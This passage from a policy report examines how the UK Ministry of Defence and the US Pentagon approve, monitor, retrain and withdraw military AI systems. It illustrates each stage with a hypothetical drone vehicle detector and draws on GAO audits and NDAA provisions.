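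The proposal leaves the criteria, the methods and the choice of reviewers to each program. It also has no step for abandoning a system, so the team keeps testing and improving until the reviewers accept the case. A determined team could therefore get approval either by making the detector good enough or by rewriting the argument until tired reviewers accept it. Kapusta and colleagues acknowledge that programs will need more detail before they can apply the process.

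Two reviewers may also disagree about the same assurance case. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), which reports on discussions with people from the field, lists the lack of objective acceptance criteria as a problem, since different auditors should ideally reach the same verdict. It adds that auditors need a high level of expertise in both safety and data science. An army could find out how serious the disagreement is by having two panels review the same case independently.

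### Who can refuse a system

In Britain, the ethical risk rating determines how senior the person who approves a system must be, but several other people can also withhold their agreement. According to the UK Ministry of Defence:

- Risk owners judge whether the evidence is adequate. Before a team reuses an existing model, the risk owner must have enough information about its known errors and weaknesses.
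- When one part of the ministry hands a system to another, the Responsible AI Senior Officer (RAISO) on the receiving side must understand and accept the risk.
- When the ministry uses AI developed abroad, the RAISO must be satisfied that it meets British policy.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), its first public report on the work of RAISOs, describes their role as strategic and says that they do not act as developers, testers or certifiers. This is reasonable, because one senior officer could hardly check every system in the army. But an officer who has to accept the detector's risk needs advisers who understand why 299 clean flights are stronger evidence than 30.

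The directive is also unclear about who must inform the RAISO. It requires the leaders of "medium or high risk" projects to do so, but the five levels of ethical risk are minor, moderate, major, severe and critical. The detector's team would have to guess whether "moderate" means "medium".

When a system falls short, the team can improve it and test it again, or the risk owner can accept the shortfall. The team can also narrow the claim, which takes the least work and is the easiest option to abuse. In the trial, the detector found only half the tanks. If the team removes tanks from the stated scope, the detector has found 260 of the remaining 280 vehicles, or 93 percent, which exceeds the 90 percent requirement without any change to the software.

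That may be an honest decision, since a detector for trucks and carriers could still be useful. But the approving official should compare the new scope with the reason for buying the system. If the army wanted it mainly to find tanks, the case no longer supports that use.

In the United States, the operational test office can reject inadequate test plans for programs on its oversight list. Kapusta and colleagues do not name an official who must accept the finished assurance case, so a program would have to check its own organization's rules.

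### Requirements the Pentagon can waive

Under the January 2026 AI strategy, the Pentagon's new Barrier Removal Board can waive requirements that do not come from statute, and much of the detailed American guidance on testing AI is only department policy. For example, the board could presumably waive Manual 5000.101's requirement that testers withhold an independent test set from developers.

Suppose the detector's program managers ask to skip the withheld set because collecting it would take four months. The board might have a good reason to agree, such as soldiers already under attack from hidden vehicles. But a waiver only removes the duty to collect the evidence. The army still wouldn't know whether the detector works on pictures its developer has never seen, and the assurance case would lack that evidence.

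A sensible waiver would therefore identify the claim that is no longer supported by evidence, name the person who accepts the risk and expire on a fixed date. The program could field the detector now and collect the withheld pictures during its first four months in service. Without an expiry date, nobody would have much reason to collect them.

Congress can put a requirement beyond the board's authority by writing it into law. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes several such requirements. Section 1507 bars the department from eliminating certain cyber assessment teams that support operational tests unless it first gives Congress a specified certification. Section 1512 requires a security policy for all of the department's AI, covering dangers such as poisoned training data. To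 speed up approvals, Section 1521 sets mandatory timelines for the officials who authorize cloud software.

### What Section 1533 requires

Section 1533 of the same act could do more to change how the Pentagon approves AI. Its text appears in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws and policies. Congress ordered the department to form a team under the head of CDAO and to write a standard framework for assessing AI models:

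| Deadline | What the department must do |
|---|---|
| June 1, 2026 | Set up the team |
| January 1, 2027 | Choose organizations to lead on particular uses of AI |
| June 1, 2027 | Finish the framework |
| January 1, 2028 | Finish assessing all major AI systems |
| December 31, 2030 | Close the team, having named a successor by June 30 |

The framework must include performance standards, test procedures, documentation rules, security requirements and compliance with ethical principles. The team must also match the level of assessment to the risk of each use. The framework could supply the common thresholds that the Responsible AI Toolkit and Manual 5000.101 lack. For example, the team might decide that every system that helps choose targets needs a field trial with a stated minimum number of independent cases. The team could also comply by writing a standard that requires each program to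 set its own thresholds, which would change little.

The compulsory assessments cover only "major" systems. To count as major, a system must be part of an important information system or materially affect one; support military activities or the department's other functions; and be used by at least 500 people in the department each year. If the army trained one soldier in each of 300 platoons to use the detector, it would fall below the threshold. With two soldiers in each platoon, it could qualify. Scheduling software with thousands of users might qualify, while an AI system that guides a munition and has 60 operators would not, even though its mistakes could kill people.

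The user threshold is a sensible way to limit the work, but it measures how many people use a system rather than how much harm it could do. Congress partly makes up for this by requiring guidelines for evaluating future models, regardless of how many users they have.

The team's listed members include information officers, AI chiefs, acquisition executives and the under secretary for research and engineering, but not the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. The secretary may add other offices. Without the operational testers, the team could easily write a framework under which a model's score on stored data is enough.

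The schedule leaves seven months between the completion of the framework and the last assessment. If one in ten of the department's 378 known uses of AI qualified as major, the assessors would have to finish more than five assessments a month. They could do that if they reviewed existing test results, but probably not if they ran new field trials.

It is unclear whether the department set up the team by June 1, 2026. The law requires the department to brief the congressional defense committees within 30 days of completing each step, but doesn't require a public announcement. The 2027 authorization act may add to these duties. The House subcommittee's draft includes testing rules, but Congress could still change or drop them.

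### Monitoring a system in service

Approval rests on evidence about the past, so the UK Ministry of Defence requires teams to monitor both a system's operating environment and its performance, at a rate that suits the context. For important or risky decisions, it recommends that a subject expert make additional checks on the output.

Monitoring the surroundings is fairly cheap, because software can compare new pictures with those from the tests. One common measure is the population stability index:

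$$PSI = \sum_i (s_i - t_i)\,\ln\frac{s_i}{t_i}$$

Here *t* is the share of test pictures in category *i*, and *s* is the share of pictures from service in the same category. Suppose the army sorts its drone pictures by light:

| Light | Share in tests | Share in service |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | 50% | 20% |
| Overcast | 40% | 40% |
| Dim | 10% | 40% |

The index is 0.69, well above 0.25, the level analysts often treat as a sign of a large shift. The army now uses the detector mostly in lighting conditions that the tests hardly covered. The detector may still work well, but the test results are no longer a good basis for judging whether it does.

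Monitoring performance is harder because soldiers see only some of the system's errors. If they record which boxes turn out to contain real vehicles, the army can track precision. But they can't record vehicles that nobody noticed, so recall could fall for months without any sign on the tablet.

One remedy is to have reviewers watch stored video each month until they have seen 100 military vehicles, then count how many the detector marked. Suppose the team investigates whenever that number is 84 or lower:

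| True recall | Chance that a monthly check starts an investigation |
|---|---|
| 90% (no decline) | 4% |
| 85% | 43% |
| 80% | 87% |

The check catches a large decline quickly, but it has about an 18 percent chance of missing a decline to 85 percent three months in a row. Even if the detector's performance hasn't declined, there is a 39 percent chance of at least one needless investigation in a year. Checking more vehicles would reduce both problems but require more video. On a quiet front with two vehicles an hour, 100 vehicles already take 50 hours of video.

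The reviewers may also miss camouflaged trucks that the detector missed, which would make its recall look better than it is. To check for this, the army could occasionally hide a few of its own vehicles along the drone's route, since it would know exactly where they were.

Kapusta and colleagues add that someone should collect and regularly review operator complaints, failure reports and new regulations. They would also reassess the system at fixed intervals, after major changes and whenever an unexpected risk appears. In their framework, a system stays assured only while this work continues.

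It is uncertain how often American programs plan to do this. In GAO's 2025 survey of ten uses of AI, seven respondents said that the system's outputs would be continuously monitored after deployment and three did not know, according to EconoTimes. The respondents were reporting intentions, and could say "yes" without having a reviewer, a budget or a monthly target.

### Regression tests after retraining

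When monitoring reveals a problem, the obvious response is to retrain the model. The tests of old behavior that British teams must then repeat are called regression tests, because they check that the system has not gone backwards. Suppose the army retrains the detector on winter pictures and compares recall in four conditions:

| Condition | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Summer, clear | 92% | 91% |
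| Summer, haze | 86% | 85% |
| Winter, clear | 61% | 84% |
| Trucks under nets | 70% | 52% |
| **Average** | **77%** | **78%** |

The new version solves the winter problem, and the average goes up slightly. But the detector now misses nearly half the trucks under nets. A team that tested only winter pictures or looked only at the average would call the update a success.

Checking more conditions makes false alarms more likely. If the team compares the two versions on sixteen scenes, and each comparison has a 5 percent chance of showing a decline by luck, the chance of at least one false alarm is 56 percent. A rule that blocks every update with any apparent decline would therefore block many good ones. The team can instead repeat the failed scenes with different vehicles, since a real decline will usually show up again and one caused by luck usually won't.

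An AI system's performance can change even if the model doesn't, so the UK Ministry of Defence also requires a new demonstration after substantive changes to the system that runs the AI, such as a different processor or operating system. Kapusta and colleagues want procedures to verify that every unit has the right version. If half the platoons have the new detector and half have the old one, a combined monthly recall figure won't accurately measure the performance of either version.

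### Taking a system out of use

The British rules on withdrawal are strict in principle. If AI presents an unacceptable ethical risk, for example because severe harm is already occurring, its development or use must stop safely until people can manage the risk. A system that behaves outside acceptable bounds in use must be withdrawn until someone "at the appropriate level" has reviewed it.

The directive does not specify who gives the order to stop, or how far performance has to fall. A team could settle both questions in advance. For the detector, the plan might be:

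| What happens | Action | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| A monthly check finds 84 vehicles or fewer | Check another 100 within a week | Project team |
| The second check also fails | Stop using it in the affected conditions | Risk owner |
| Snow covers the ground | Watch the video unaided | Platoon commander |
| A false report leads to an attack on civilians | Stop all use and investigate | Any commander, at once |

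Without a plan like this, the decision falls to people who have reasons to wait. The project team has a reputation to protect, and the platoon may prefer a poor detector to none. The plan also has to cover what soldiers do afterwards. After a year of relying on the detector, they may be out of practice at searching the video themselves, so the army should have them search without it from time to time.

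### Why contracts leave out monitoring

Fifty hours of video a month means 600 hours of paid work a year. Contracts often don't provide for this, probably in part because the buying process was designed for equipment. The think tank CSIS points out that Britain still buys software and AI through a framework built for physical platforms. Unlike a truck, which will be much the same six months after passing its trials, a model that tested well may be failing by then because the enemy has adapted.

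The UK Ministry of Defence recommends, but does not require, that contracts "consider" support throughout a system's life and make clear who owns the models and tests. A buyer who leaves these terms out still has to monitor performance but may have no right to the information that would explain a decline. If the detector starts to miss trucks, the supplier could refuse to show which trucks were in the training data, or charge heavily to do so.

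The same problem occurs in the United States. Bot Mutiny reports that an Air Force respondent told GAO that industry partners' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics.

Buyers also learn little from each other. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026) examined 13 AI purchases by four federal agencies, including four by the Pentagon. The auditors read 44 contracts and agreements signed between September 2018 and February 2025. They found that none of the agencies systematically collected lessons from these purchases, because their policies did not require it.

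If one Pentagon program finds a good contract clause on testing or data rights, the next may have to work it out again from scratch. The White House budget office wants agencies to share such knowledge through an online repository, but officials at all four agencies told GAO they were not ready to do so. GAO recommended that each agency change its policy to require the collection of lessons, and all four agreed. The remedy is modest, but a library of clauses that worked would help a contracting officer who has never bought a neural network.

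### Britain's annual statements

Every year, the executive board of each main division of the British ministry must send the Second Permanent Secretary a statement of AI ethical assurance supported by auditable evidence. These statements are the closest thing in the British system to a regular check on compliance with the directive.

The public sees only a summary. In the October 2025 report, the UK Ministry of Defence names 17 organizations that have a Responsible AI Senior Officer (RAISO), including the Army and the hydrographic office. It describes its progress on responsible AI as "formative". Over half of the organizations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, and a minority were not yet using AI.

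The ministry is fairly open about its difficulties. All the statements identified a shortage of suitably qualified and experienced people as the main problem. Organizations also asked for more consistent contract terms. The ministry warns that organizations without enough expertise may duplicate work and frustrate suppliers. Several had adapted the central assurance framework to their own work, which is sensible for organizations as different as a shipyard and an air force but makes their statements harder to compare.

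The ministry's favorable conclusions are harder to check. It finds that the level of governance matches the level of AI activity, and that local management of ethical risks is appropriate. Both may be true, but the report includes no test results and no figures for AI systems in use, approvals refused or systems withdrawn. The ministry promises to act on the report's recommendations, but the published version does not list them.

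The ministry could make the next report much more useful by adding a single table that shows, for each organization, how many systems it assessed at each level of risk, how many it sent back for more work and how many it stopped using. These totals would not help an enemy fool a particular detector. If no organization ever refused or withdrew a system, readers might reasonably wonder how demanding the process was.

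Compliance with even a small rule can be hard to verify. The directive requires any product made with AI, including a document, to state that fact. The directive itself and the RAISO report both follow this rule by disclosing some help from AI. But the ministry does not centrally track the use of AI in policy documents, as Thomas reports from a Freedom of Information request, so it has no central record of how often staff obey the rule.

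### What audits and outside studies found

The US GAO's October 2026 audit found that during the months when the Pentagon's Responsible AI council did not meet, officials from four parts of the department ran into problems that they said collaboration could have eased. Bot Mutiny reports that the Air Force had trouble getting examples of good practice from others while it built its own oversight, and the Joint Staff struggled to coordinate work on the department's 2022 plan.

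The council is meeting again, but it still has no charter that sets out its duties or how often it should meet, and GAO warned that it could lapse again. CDAO has also moved down a level. According to GAO, its chief reported directly to the deputy secretary until August 2025, and the office now belongs to the under secretary for research and engineering.

GAO recommended creating a charter for the council and addressing the seven unfilled posts in the Responsible AI office. According to EconoTimes, the department agreed with both recommendations by email, but GAO listed no completion date. The agreement is a weak sign that the department will act soon. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out earlier recommendations on AI collaboration and staffing, which were still open in May 2026.

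The auditors had no complete list of systems to work from. CDAO officials told them that the number of AI uses was probably higher than 378. GAO noted in April that the department, unlike most federal agencies, does not have to maintain and publish an inventory of its AI. An audit is unlikely to cover an unlisted detector, even one that performs badly.

British researchers Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow reviewed the requirements of the UK's JSP 936 directive in a 2026 paper and identified eight areas of difficulty, according to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*. These include whether evidence and arguments are adequate, how teams manage the evidence, and how people and AI interact. The researchers consider the directive a good foundation that still needs better methods, more guidance and more capable organizations.

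The study is an interpretation of the directive's text, so it can show where teams are likely to struggle but not how many have. Its conclusions, however, fit well with what the ministry's own organizations reported.

Independent assurance companies could supply some of the missing expertise. *Growing the UK’s AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026) looks at how Britain could expand that market. A company that the supplier selects and pays has a reason to be lenient, because it will want more work from that supplier. The ministry could avoid this by choosing the company itself, even if the supplier pays.

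Outside critics want stronger limits. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) made this case in October, after the new government had reaffirmed its plans for military AI. That month, *Britain's military AI revolution* (Overton, 2026), from the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, argued more broadly that secrecy, reliance on private contractors and weak safeguards raise concerns about human control.

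The ministry has said publicly that local teams should manage most risks, so that safeguards don't slow development unnecessarily, and that very senior officials or ministers may have to approve the most contentious uses. It also takes advice from an ethics panel that includes critics and had met ten times by October 2025. The panel reviews draft policies and real cases, but the ministry does not describe it as having the power to block a system.

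Neither NATO nor India appears to have published a comparable audit of how its AI assurance works in practice, though either may have carried one out internally.

Studies of public documents can make assurance look better or worse than it is. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) cautions that secret programs may already have closed some of the gaps that researchers identify, and that public documents leave out much of what experienced test staff do informally. But formal frameworks are overrepresented in those documents, so outsiders may also credit a ministry with procedures that few teams follow. Auditors with security clearances can see more. GAO, for example, used a classified list of more than 200 AI activities to help choose the four Pentagon cases for its April report.
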